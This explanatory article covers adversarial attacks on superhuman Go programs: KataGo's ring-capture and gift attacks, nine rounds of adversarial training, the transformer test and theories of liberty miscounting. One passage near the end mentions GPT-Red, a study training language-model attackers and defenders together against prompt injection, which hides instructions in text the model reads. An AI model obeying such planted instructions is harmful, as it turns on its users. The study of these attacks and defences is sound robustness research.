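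Go players call this "sending two, returning one". Black can escape by making a threat elsewhere that White has to answer. That changes the rest of the board, so playing B1 no longer repeats an earlier position. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few threats to make.

*Positional adversarial training* includes a full game of this kind, in which KataGo played White. By move 24 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent. The adversary spent much of the game placing stones inside KataGo's territory, where correct play would eventually capture them. KataGo first offered two stones for capture at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and kept offering them. At move 263 the adversary made its first eye at the top of the board, and from then on a sacrifice there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that sacrifice at move 344 and could not recapture, so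 the group lived. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

Tseng and colleagues find the gift strange because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Offering the stones would be useless even without superko, since recapturing only restores the earlier position. A human can defend by not offering them.

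This attack depends on the rules more than the cyclic attack does, since capturing a ring works under any normal rules. Situational superko, another common version of the rule, forbids a repeated position only if the same player is to move. In the corner above, Black was to move before the gift, but White would be to move after the recapture, so Black could recapture.

The gift attack also becomes much less effective as KataGo searches more. The sequence in the corner is only four moves long, so KataGo can find the problem quickly once it searches there. In February 2024 Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training as well.

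### Which attacks a person could copy

Pelrine learned all three of the newer styles of attack and beat the December 2023 network with each of them.

| Attack | KataGo's search | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 visit | Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed |
| Ring with a double cut | 512 visits | More than 20 failures before the first win |
| Large ring | 4,096 visits | Won on the third attempt |

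The win with the gift attack doesn't count as beating a superhuman program, because KataGo used only one visit. At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine set up the shapes without trouble, but KataGo never offered the stones. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the rest of the board has to be finely balanced. The attack fails if KataGo finds a much better move elsewhere or searches the corner thoroughly enough to find the danger, and people find that balance hard to judge.

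The double-cut ring was the hardest to copy. In many of the failed games, Pelrine completed the whole plan, but KataGo responded to the threat and saved the ring. In the game that worked, Pelrine added a distraction. At move 277 he threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. The move looked like an ordinary attempt to win points, but it also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let the tail go, apparently because connecting it would have killed everything. It could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere at move 280 and lost the ring too.

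The larger ring was easier, even though KataGo used eight times as much search. Pelrine gave the surrounding groups plenty of liberties and let the ring have an eye, which had seemed to help in some earlier attacks. He played against the December 2023 network, rather than the May 2024 network that the adversary had trained to beat, so that he could compare the difficulty with his earlier games. His win therefore doesn't show that a person can beat KataGo after the February 2024 additions.

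These games also show that the patch made the attack harder for people. In early 2023 Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Against the patched network, one win with the double-cut ring took more than 20 failed attempts.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The February 2024 additions are the latest documented change to KataGo's cyclic training data. The update log on KataGo's training website, which covers January 2022 to April 2026, doesn't mention cyclic positions. But it has no entry for the original patch either, so Wu may still be using cyclic positions. The April 2025 release changed the training data, but only to support experiments with predicting the value of individual moves.

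In mid-2026 volunteers were still producing about 133,000 training games a week. The current share that start from cyclic positions is not public, but if it is still a few tenths of a per cent, that would be several hundred games a week.

The strongest networks no longer come only from the official run. In March and April 2026 the site added two strong networks from a contributor known as hzy, supported by the company ZhiziGo, and KataGo began using the second for self-play. The first had trained mostly on KataGo's public data, so it probably learned from the cyclic games in that data. By early August KataGo had also released networks based on transformers, a different design. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it doesn't mention rings.

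No one appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against any official network released after May 2024. The May 2024 test used the best network of the same size as the December 2023 target, not the strongest KataGo available. On 2 May 2024 the KataGo project had uploaded the first of a series of larger networks, which it expected to be stronger.

KataGo's published ratings can't establish whether the training on cyclic positions worked, because they come from games between KataGo networks. A network can raise its rating without ever facing an opponent that tries to capture a ring of its stones.

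Morse's belief that the cyclic attack would no longer have worked in Seoul is therefore untested. It is probably right about the original attack, which had almost stopped working by May 2023. But all three patched networks that the researchers attacked lost to a modified version, and testing whether a 2026 network does any better would require training a new adversary against it.

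## Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training devoted only a few tenths of a per cent of its games to cyclic positions, and Wu added new kinds only after somebody had found them. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a more determined defender, training against each new attack in turn, would eventually leave no attacks to find. In early 2023 *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had described both possible answers: "one or two bugs" that more training could remove, or "a huge field of miscalibrations" that would always leave room for a new adversary.

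### Three standards of robustness

Any player can lose to a stronger one, so a lost game doesn't by itself show that a program is fragile. Tseng and colleagues judged their programs by three standards.

The first compares the program with people. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game can stop it at any point and let a person of ordinary skill choose some moves for the program. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. For example, in the cyclic game that Pelrine analysed, the observer could stop play at move 189 and let an amateur save KataGo's ring. The result has to be deliberate because some beginners capture doomed stones out of habit and may save a ring by accident. They would lose that protection as they improved and stopped wasting moves.

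The second standard is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games while using no more computation per move than its victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since an attack that needs less training may exist. For example, the original cyclic adversary was already winning more than half its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training, so the minimum for winning half is at most 750 GPU-days. The standard makes sense only if the attacker can't copy the network's weights, because a copy would win half its games against the original with no training.

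The third standard is that as a program searches more, its results against an attacker should improve about as fast as its results against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. KataGo meets this standard against the gift attack, which soon stopped working once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits, but not against the larger, oblong ring.

### The procedure

Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 network, which they call v0, and the original cyclic adversary, a0. In round 1 they trained v0 further against a0 to get v1, and then trained a0 further against v1 to get a1. They repeated this until they had v9 and a9.

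In its half of each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary, which stayed fixed, and the other 82 per cent against itself to preserve its general skill. It learned only from its own moves, so a game against the adversary gave it half as much data about moves as a self-play game. About 90 per cent of that data therefore came from self-play. In preliminary tests, a self-play share of 80 per cent or less often made the network much weaker, while a share of 95 per cent or more made it slower to learn to beat the adversary.

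The victim used 300 visits a move and the adversary 600. They used similar amounts of compute, because only about half of the adversary's visits call the victim's much larger network. The adversary creates the dangerous positions itself, so this method, unlike the official patch, doesn't need hand-picked ones.

The researchers stopped training the victim when its win rate levelled off. They stopped training the adversary when it won most of its games against a victim using a chosen number of visits, or when it had used up its budget. They did not apply the adversary's rule consistently. The early adversaries worked up to victims using 1,024 visits, but later ones improved so slowly that the team often accepted far fewer.

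| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Attack took 18 times as much computation as defence, though the exact ratio depends on some of the team's choices. They think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in round 4 by starting the adversary against the finished victim at very few visits, instead of against a half-trained version. They also trained round 9's adversary, a9, only to test v9, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to about 15. Either way, most of the defender's computation went to finding attacks to learn from.

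### Each victim beats the old attacks and loses to the next

At 256 visits, each victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95 per cent of games. With 16 visits or more, it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round.

But the victims rarely reached a 100 per cent win rate, even against opponents that play Go very badly. In round 1 the win rate stopped rising after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers trained for another 47 GPU-days hoping to reach 100 per cent. Every victim remained easy to beat when it searched very little. In round 9 the victim's win rate at 8 visits rose from 49 to 74 per cent, while at 300 visits it stayed at around 97 per cent.

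The last adversary, a9, then beat v9 in 59 per cent of games when v9 used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when v9 used 65,536, although a9 had trained only against opponents using up to 512. This is a poor result for v9 by the third standard, because sixteen times as much search only about doubled its odds of winning. In ordinary play, the same increase would improve them about 30-fold.

Some adversaries, especially a5, a6 and a8, did badly against the victims they had trained to beat. Those victims, v5, v6 and v8, were still vulnerable, since a9 beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining the first plan that worked a little. If so, the victims in the following rounds had less to learn from, and the nine rounds improved the defence less than they could have.

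All nine adversaries captured rings. They varied the size and position of the ring, and above all the group inside it:

- a1 made a small living group inside the ring, and got the victim to build a ring with an eye.
- a2 made the inside group very large.
- a4 to a6 first claimed territory of their own and let the victim invade it. The invading stones cut off a small group at the edge of the territory and formed a ring around it.
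- a7 and a8 built the inside group around one to three kos.
- a9 started with two kos, then gave them up for a small diamond of stones, which the victim surrounded with a square.

A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all, because capturing the inside group in time always works. The victims had to learn each variation separately, or at least did not learn enough from one to be safe from the next. So v9 fails the first standard, even though it has had more practice against rings than any human player is likely to get.

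### Two attackers from outside

a9 had an unusual advantage because it came from a line of adversaries that had trained against every version of the victim. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against v9 to imitate an outsider who has access only to the finished program.

They started the first, the "atari" adversary, from the early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. It learned to build them anyway, using a shape called the bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them:

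```
4  . . . . .
3  . X . X .
2  . X . X .
1  . . . . .
   A B C D E
```

If White plays at C2 or C3, Black connects the pairs at the other point. Strong players therefore treat the two pairs as already connected. The atari adversary gets v9 to build a long ring that includes several of these joints, and surrounds it with stones in atari, which v9 could capture on its next move. It then threatens to split one of the joints. In response, v9 connects the joint, which is nearly always the right move, but here it fills one of the ring's last liberties and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. Capturing one of the stones in atari instead would have saved the ring.

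The researchers trained the second outsider starting from the original cyclic adversary. They call it the "stall" adversary because it passes on its first few moves. When it passed as Black, v9 could have won immediately on komi by passing too, but a KataGo setting prevented this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another way to capture a ring.

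| Adversary | Total training | Win rate against v9 at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 1,401 GPU-days | 81% | 4% |
| Stall | 2,434 GPU-days | 91% | 5% |

Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than v9 had in the 512-visit games, but they didn't win by searching more. The stall adversary did just as well with 64 visits, and the atari adversary won 13 per cent of its games even with no search.

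The atari adversary had used less than 5 per cent as much computation as v9, if v9's total includes the computation used for all the adversaries it trained against. If only v9's own training counts, the figure is about 6 per cent. Both figures are small, so v9 does badly on the second standard when it uses 512 visits, which should already be enough for superhuman play.

The adversaries' low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best result for the defence. Eight times as much search improved v9's odds against the atari adversary about 100-fold, compared with roughly 13-fold in ordinary play, so v9 easily meets the third standard against this opponent. Both adversaries' progress had levelled off, and further training didn't seem to help.

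### The price in ordinary strength

The defence made the program slightly weaker at normal Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against v9. Tseng and colleagues estimate the gap at 107 points on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use to calculate expected results from rating differences.

The loss of strength matters little against people. The team estimated v9's rating at about 5,017 points, while the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024 was 3,877. It matters more to someone who wants the strongest possible engine. Some of the loss may have other causes. To keep the work simple, the team trained the victims under a single set of rules, without handicap games or varied komi, and switched off several other features of KataGo's self-play. They did not run the same training without the adversary, so it is unclear how much of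 the loss came from playing against it.

### Too little generalisation, or too few rounds?

These results may mean that this kind of defence doesn't work. On this reading, the victim learns to beat the attacks it has seen but doesn't learn the general idea of a ring, so each new variation needs its own round of training. David Wu's reply to a comment on *Beyond the Board* supports this. He pointed out that the atari attack is still a cyclic attack, and doubted that the particular variant an adversary settles on means much. If he is right, v9 still hadn't learned one idea well enough after nine rounds of training.

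The other reading is that the defence was working but ended too soon. *Beyond the Board* stresses that the new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The comparison depends on how much the victim searches. At 256 visits, the atari adversary won more than 60 per cent of games against v9 after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the 2022 network. But at 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 94 per cent of games against the 2022 network after 1,206 GPU-days, while the atari adversary won 4 per cent against v9 after 1,401.

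Later attacks may also have needed more compute. The adversary took 238 GPU-days in round 1 and 439 in round 2 to work up to opponents with 1,024 visits. In round 9, it reached only 512 visits after 1,005 GPU-days. However, the round 1 figure is an estimate of what an efficient run would have used, and the real run used 703 GPU-days. In round 9, the adversary also had to win 90 per cent of its games, instead of 75, before moving on from opponents with 256 or more visits.

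The results also show some sign of generalisation. The adversary with the double-cut ring, which had trained against the official December 2023 network, won only 5 per cent of its games against v9, although v9 had never trained against it. The victims got steadily better at beating this adversary up to v4 and then stopped improving. Their own adversaries started to get stuck at roughly the same point, so the later rounds may have taught the victims little because the attacks were poor. Alternatively, the method may have reached its limit. On the attacking side, a9 won 36 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without any training against it.

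The first reading describes v9 itself better. v9 still has the weakness, since it loses 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits to an opponent that plays this badly. The poor results of the two outsiders don't prove that an outsider must fail. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a plan that worked against long searches. Most attackers wouldn't be outsiders in this sense anyway, because the KataGo project publishes its networks as it trains them, and anyone can practise against the older ones.

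But the experiment is weak evidence that new attacks on Go programs can always be found. It ended because the team had used up its computing budget, and each victim faced only one new adversary per round, always a descendant of the one before. A fairer test would use many unrelated adversaries, including some that don't build rings. Tseng and colleagues think this might work, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. They recommend looking for faster ways to find attacks and for other training methods.

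### Could a person beat the final victim?

Nobody has reported beating v9 by hand, and Tseng and colleagues describe no human games against it. Pelrine did reproduce the three attacks on the patched official networks, and one on a KataGo-style program with a different kind of neural network.

The results against the patched network suggest that v9 would be hard but possible to beat. The double-cut ring worked for Pelrine only after many failures. But when KataGo later searched the critical position of the winning game with 4,096 visits, it still chose the wrong move, so the trap did not depend on the short search. The a9 attack looks like the best one for a person to copy, because it works at high visits and uses a small, simple inside group. The atari attack may be harder, since the player would have to arrange several bamboo joints and leave many stones open to capture without letting v9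 make the capture that saves the ring.

### Finding varied attacks more cheaply

Several researchers have since worked on the part of the procedure that takes the most computation, though apparently not in Go. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, without training an opponent. The method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 areas and looks for a bad starting situation in each. It makes small changes to a known situation, measures how much worse TiZero does there than another program would, and keeps the new situation if the gap is larger. This produces a varied collection of mistakes instead of one refined exploit. In Go, the method would probably find positions that an engine misjudges, like those Lan and colleagues made by adding stones. A defender could train on these positions, but an attacker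 would still need a way to reach them from an empty board.

*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) introduced GAME, a method closer to the nine rounds. GAME also improves attackers and defenders in turn, but each generation faces a set of fixed opponents. For each opponent, GAME stores the best player it has found for every distinct style of play, then picks the next set of opponents from these stored players.

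Picking these opponents is hard because two players can look different and still pose the same challenge. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) have the candidates play a tournament against the previous set of opponents. If one attacker gives defender A the most trouble and another gives defender B the most, the two attackers test different skills, and the method is designed to keep both. On Pong and two chasing games, this produced better and more varied players than choosing by style of play. In Go, it might have prevented several rounds in a row from producing much the same ring. But a game of Pong takes almost no compute to simulate, whereas a single Go adversary took hundreds of GPU-days.

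Varied attackers also matter for testing a finished defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defended programs against 432 attackers, all trained by the same method but with different settings. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another. Two outside adversaries are very few by comparison, and the 4 and 5 per cent win rates at 4,096 visits may partly reflect how the team happened to train those two.

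The most encouraging comparison comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training attackers and defenders together made the defenders almost steadily better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The defenders improved on tests that were not part of the training. However, a fixed set of tests doesn't measure resistance to a new attacker trained against the finished model. The Go victims also did well against fixed attacks, and v9 beat the double-cut adversary 95 per cent of the time without ever having trained against it. But a9, which was trained specifically to beat v9, showed that the weakness was still there.

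## A transformer network and the search for the cause

KataGo still misjudged rings after nine rounds of training against them, and engines from other developers make the same mistake. This suggests that the errors have a shared cause. As far as anyone knows, the programs all use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, and all learned mainly by playing against themselves. David Wu proposed a specific way a convolutional network could misjudge a ring.

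### Counting the same liberty twice

In each layer of a convolutional network, every point combines its own information with that of the points directly around it, so information travels at most one point per layer. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compared this to a game of telephone. To count the liberties of a long group, the network can pass a running total from one stone to the next, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

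This is how it would work for a row of five stones, if every liberty touches only one stone:

```
Stone                 A  B  C  D  E
Own liberties         1  0  2  0  1
Count passed right    1  1  3  3  4
Count passed left     4  3  3  1  1
```

Stone C adds its own 2 liberties to the 1 from B and the 1 from D, and gets the correct total of 4. The other stones also get 4.

If l(i) is the number of stone i's own liberties, the count it passes to the right in layer t is

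m(i, t) = l(i) + m(i − 1, t − 1)

In a row, this count stops growing once it includes the stone at the far end, but in a ring it keeps growing because there is no end. In a ring of 20 stones with five liberties, each stone has received a count of 5 from each side after 20 layers, and 10 from each side after 40. The group's total would then be about 20 liberties instead of five. A group with 20 liberties rarely needs defending, and KataGo plays as if its rings don't need defending either.

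A correct method would collect all the group's liberties in a set and count each one once, but the network would need extra memory to track which ones it had already counted. Wu pointed out that programmers often make the same mistake when they forget to record which locations a search has visited. Such code works on branching structures but fails on loops.

Based on Wu's estimate of how rare large, unsafe rings are, the simple method gives the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of games, so training does little to replace it. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to process the whole ring. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right, even if some details were wrong.

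The explainer's author doubted that the theory was a complete explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that the theory predicts this success, since those problems contain no large ring. Wu's comparison of closed and open chains also supports the theory, because KataGo misjudged only the closed ones, whether their liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

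Other observations fit less well. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo can also misjudge a ring with one stone missing, which they think the network still treats as a ring. In its early plan against KataGo without search, the adversary usually captured groups that were not rings, so it may have exploited a separate weakness in counting liberties.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring. In a pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same, but it drastically changed many KataGo networks' evaluations. In a second, hand-made pair, the score and every group's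 liberties also stayed the same. The ring was dead in both of these pairs and alive in a third.

They also compared nine networks from KataGo's official run: the 2022 network, four earlier and four later. The two newest had trained on cyclic positions. In the early layers, all nine responded to a ring in much the same way. The newest network's response began to differ clearly from the 2022 network's at around layer 16, and the difference was especially clear from layers 21 and 22 onward.

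The clearest differences were at layer 26, which has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In two or three of them, the newest network's activations differed from the 2022 network's across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the 2022 network's activations on a position with a ring and on the same position with the ring broken. So retraining changes these channels much as breaking the ring does. The effect was fainter for the living ring. It disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone.

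This doesn't prove that the channels cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues note that the networks start to differ several layers earlier, so layer 26 "may not be the root cause". The channels could also just record the network's estimate of who is winning. Breaking the ring and retraining both change that estimate, so a channel that recorded it would change in both cases. The signs of the activations also depended on whose turn it was, as expected if the channels described the position from the perspective of the player to move.

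The analysis doesn't test the double-counting theory directly either, because it doesn't identify any channel that counts liberties. A stronger test would be to change the suspect channels by hand and see whether KataGo then evaluates the ring correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels but don't report trying it. Haoxing Du, who had studied the inside of Leela Zero's policy network, commented on the explainer that a group looking into liberty counting "didn't get very far". Du still thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

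### A Go program without convolutions

If convolution causes the weakness, a program with another kind of network should not have it. Wu had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The research team had already tried convolutional networks whose layers take in a larger neighbourhood, and the problem didn't improve. But those networks had trained on old KataGo games, so they may have learned the mistake from the data.

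Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer from scratch, using only games it played against itself. A vision transformer divides its input into patches. In each layer, every patch can take in information from every other patch, however far apart they are:

new information at patch i = Σ w(i, j) · v(j)

Here v(j) is the information from patch j, and w(i, j) is the weight of that information for patch i. The network calculates the weights from the contents of the patches, and they add up to 1. One layer can therefore combine information about stones in opposite corners, while 3-by-3 convolutions alone would need at least 18 layers.

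The researchers padded the board to 20 by 20 points and split it into 100 patches of 2 by 2. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, including the policy and value heads, but replaced everything in between. They started with four transformer layers, then moved to eight and finally 16. They trained each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it began to play its own.

The training run used 1,247 GPU-days because the network used higher numerical precision than it needed. The researchers report 563 GPU-days, which is what an efficient run would have used. As a control, they trained a small convolutional network with the same method. It learned faster than the smallest transformer and ended up about as strong as the middle one, with a fifth as many parameters.

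Tseng and colleagues estimate that the transformer has a rating of 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the human record of 3,877. *Vision transformer*, the team's web page about the experiment, gives the program's rating as 3,877. A version with 65,536 visits reached ninth place on the KGS server. Strong professionals rarely play there, so the team also paid two professionals to play against it.

| Opponent | Basic thinking time | Result |
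|---|---|---|
| Yilun Yang, 7 dan | 90 minutes | Transformer won by 12 points |
| Ryan Li, 4 dan, first game | 5 minutes | Li won by resignation |
| Ryan Li, rematch | 5 minutes | Transformer won by 4 points |

Li won the first game with the Flying Dagger opening. The transformer had no special training for this opening, unlike KataGo. Li agreed to avoid it in the rematch. Two wins in three games, one of them with a restricted opening, are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit the estimate from games against KataGo networks of known strength.

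### The transformer loses too

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The win rate is low, and the transformer plays well below top-human level at that setting, but the adversary loses to human beginners and had trained only against KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, during which the transformer never used more than 2,048 visits. The new adversary still won 78 per cent of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The transformer's estimated rating at that setting is 3,974, slightly above the human record.

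The new adversary tends to build a small group near the centre of a crowded board. In one game it had set up its inside group by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. A few moves later the transformer captured the inside group, which would normally let it escape the attack. But the adversary moved back into the empty space and built another group there. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

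Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against the transformer, which played at 65,536 visits. By move 56 he had built a square group for the inside of the ring. He gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early to escape. The ring was lost after move 208, and the transformer resigned after 244 moves. Tseng and colleagues say this attack was easier than any of the three Pelrine had copied against the patched KataGo networks. However, the transformer had never trained on prepared cyclic positions, so it is better compared with KataGo before the patch.

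### What the transformer test rules out

*Vision transformer* concludes that the experiment rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. The experiment does show that a program can have this weakness without them. The evidence also points to a mistake shared by both kinds of network, rather than unrelated weaknesses. The original adversary won some games against the transformer without any retraining, and the adversary trained against the transformer also did very well against the convolutional control.

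The misjudgement also depends on the ring. The researchers built a position on an 11-by-11 board that was winning for Black. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7 per cent. When given 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

But the result doesn't refute the idea of double counting. Wu explained why a convolutional network would easily learn the faulty method, but a transformer could learn it too. Each patch can add up counts from nearby patches without recording which liberties those counts include. A transformer can use information from the whole board, but it won't necessarily learn to count the whole group correctly, especially if a simpler method works in almost every training game.

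Tseng and colleagues doubt that adding a few layers to the 16-layer transformer would help, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design might. If 16 layers were too few to trace a large ring, the transformer should do much better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But the fine-tuned adversary still beat it on a 13-by-13 board, and the smallest board on which the original adversary had beaten KataGo's 2022 network was 12 by 12.

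The transformer was also smaller than the 2022 network, with about 29 million parameters compared with 47 million, and was trained with less than 3 per cent as much computation. Fine-tuning the adversary took 73 per cent as much computation as training the transformer, and the adversary's training as a whole took more than four times as much. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that the weakness can be found with little computation.

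More training didn't seem to remove the weakness either. Both the transformer and the control became vulnerable to the original adversary early on, and more so as they got stronger. Each time the researchers switched to a larger transformer with random weights, the vulnerability fell, then returned quickly as the new network learned from the old one's games. The control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength.

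### Mixing the two designs

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may help more. Ju and colleagues inserted three transformer layers among seven convolutional blocks and compared this network with one made of ten convolutional blocks. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of on self-play. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions. These positions came from that adversary's games and already contained rings.

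| Measure | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting who will own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Adversary's success rate | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Win rate against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The adversary succeeded about a third as often against the mixed network, but the ownership errors in the first row are less encouraging. The network predicts ownership on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. A network that always answered 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. The mixed network did no better than that if the average covers only the ring's stones, as the size of the error suggests. The convolutional network did much worse because it often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence.

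Ju and colleagues also mapped how much weight one point gave to others in the mixed network's transformer layers. In one position, the map highlighted exactly the white stones that stayed alive until the end of the game, even though they were scattered across the board. This shows that the information can reach distant parts of the board, but the example was hand-picked and doesn't show how the network decides which groups live.

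The order of the layers also mattered. On a 9-by-9 board, the best network they tried had two convolutional blocks before each transformer layer and won 60.8 per cent of games against KataGo networks. A pure transformer won only 39.9 per cent. This agrees with Tseng and colleagues' finding that their transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network, and suggests that local patterns are still useful in Go.

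However, this test used a fixed adversary that had trained only against KataGo. Several retrained KataGo networks also resisted the original adversary but then lost to a new one. Nobody has reported training an adversary against the mixed network, so it may lose less often only because it avoids the particular rings in those 24 positions.

Newer programs haven't settled the question. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a program that still uses AlphaGo Zero's convolutional design, but without its normalisation layers. Its input shows only the stones, the points that ko forbids and whose turn it is, so it has to learn to count liberties itself. That would make it a good program for testing the double-counting theory. KataGo's 2026 transformers are a poor test of whether a new design alone removes the weakness, because KataGo's training data now includes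 games that start from cyclic positions.

### Is self-play to blame?

Convolution is not a necessary cause, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining one. Large rings rarely arise when a program plays only itself, and its opponent always evaluates positions the same way it does. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the game gives the network no evidence of the error.

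The transformer had a different design from KataGo but developed the same weakness in the Flying Dagger opening when it learned from ordinary self-play alone. This suggests that at least some of these gaps come from what the games contain, regardless of the network's design.

But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network is evidence against self-play itself being the cause, because it was trained on human games and still misevaluated rings badly. Large unsafe rings are rare in human games too, so the common factor may be a lack of examples. The network was far from superhuman, and nobody searched it for weaknesses as thoroughly as KataGo, but it made the same mistake about rings.

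A lack of examples explains how the mistake arises better than why it persists. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the victim played almost a fifth of its games against an opponent that tried to capture rings, yet the final victim still lost to a new kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the fault may lie with deep learning more generally. A network may learn to recognise each familiar ring separately because that is easier than replacing its whole method of judging groups. A useful test would be to train a convolutional network and a transformer from scratch, with rings common from the first game, so that both see rings before they can develop a faulty method.

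### Training against many opponents

If playing a single opponent is the problem, a program could train against a varied population instead. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a small collection of players and has them play one another. It uses the results to compute an equilibrium, a mixture of players that no single player in the collection can beat on average. It then trains a new player to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds the new player to the collection and repeats.

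In Go, such a collection might contain one ordinary player, one that captures rings in the corner, and one that captures them at the side. A new player couldn't do well by fixing only one of the two weaknesses these attacks exploit.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league that worked on a similar principle. The league included "exploiters" that trained to find weaknesses in the main players. The nine rounds in Go were a very small version of this, with one exploiter at a time.

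Wang and colleagues also suggest methods that aim for an equilibrium directly. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better each alternative decision would have been and gradually shifts towards the better ones. It produced programs that beat professional poker players, but it is hard to apply to games with very many positions. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, handles a game tree 10^175 times larger than Go's. It penalises a player for moving too far from a reference strategy, which it updates as training goes on. The penalty keeps the two sides from endlessly adapting to each other's latest changes.

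These methods may suit Go's problem less well than their results elsewhere suggest. In Stratego, players can't see which piece is which, so they have to be unpredictable, and ordinary self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies. Go hides nothing, and a perfect player could play the same move every time. KataGo's difficulty with rings seems to come from misjudging positions it rarely encounters. DeepNash also learns from games against itself, so it may have the same weakness if neither side ever attacks a ring. Self-play remains common in games with hidden pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, which uses self-play to train one transformer to place a player's 40 pieces and another to move them.

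PSRO and leagues address the problem more directly because they reward new players for beating the existing ones. Tseng and colleagues think PSRO or DeepNash might discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train them away automatically, but they tested neither. Either method could require a lot of compute. The adversaries in the nine rounds took about 570 GPU-days each on average. A league with 50 of them would need roughly 28,000 GPU-days, more than the entire training of the 2022 network, even without counting the defender's training.

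They also suggest updating the victim while the adversary is learning to beat it. Every attack so far relied on a victim that stayed fixed, often for hundreds of thousands of games. An online service that learned from its losses might fix a weakness before an attacker could exploit it reliably. This wouldn't protect a network that anyone can download, because an attacker can practise against a frozen copy for as long as they like.

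## Whether players can be ranked on a single scale

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat beginners, and beginners beat the cyclic adversary. These results would rank the adversary last, but it wins 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo, so no single ranking of the four players fits every result.

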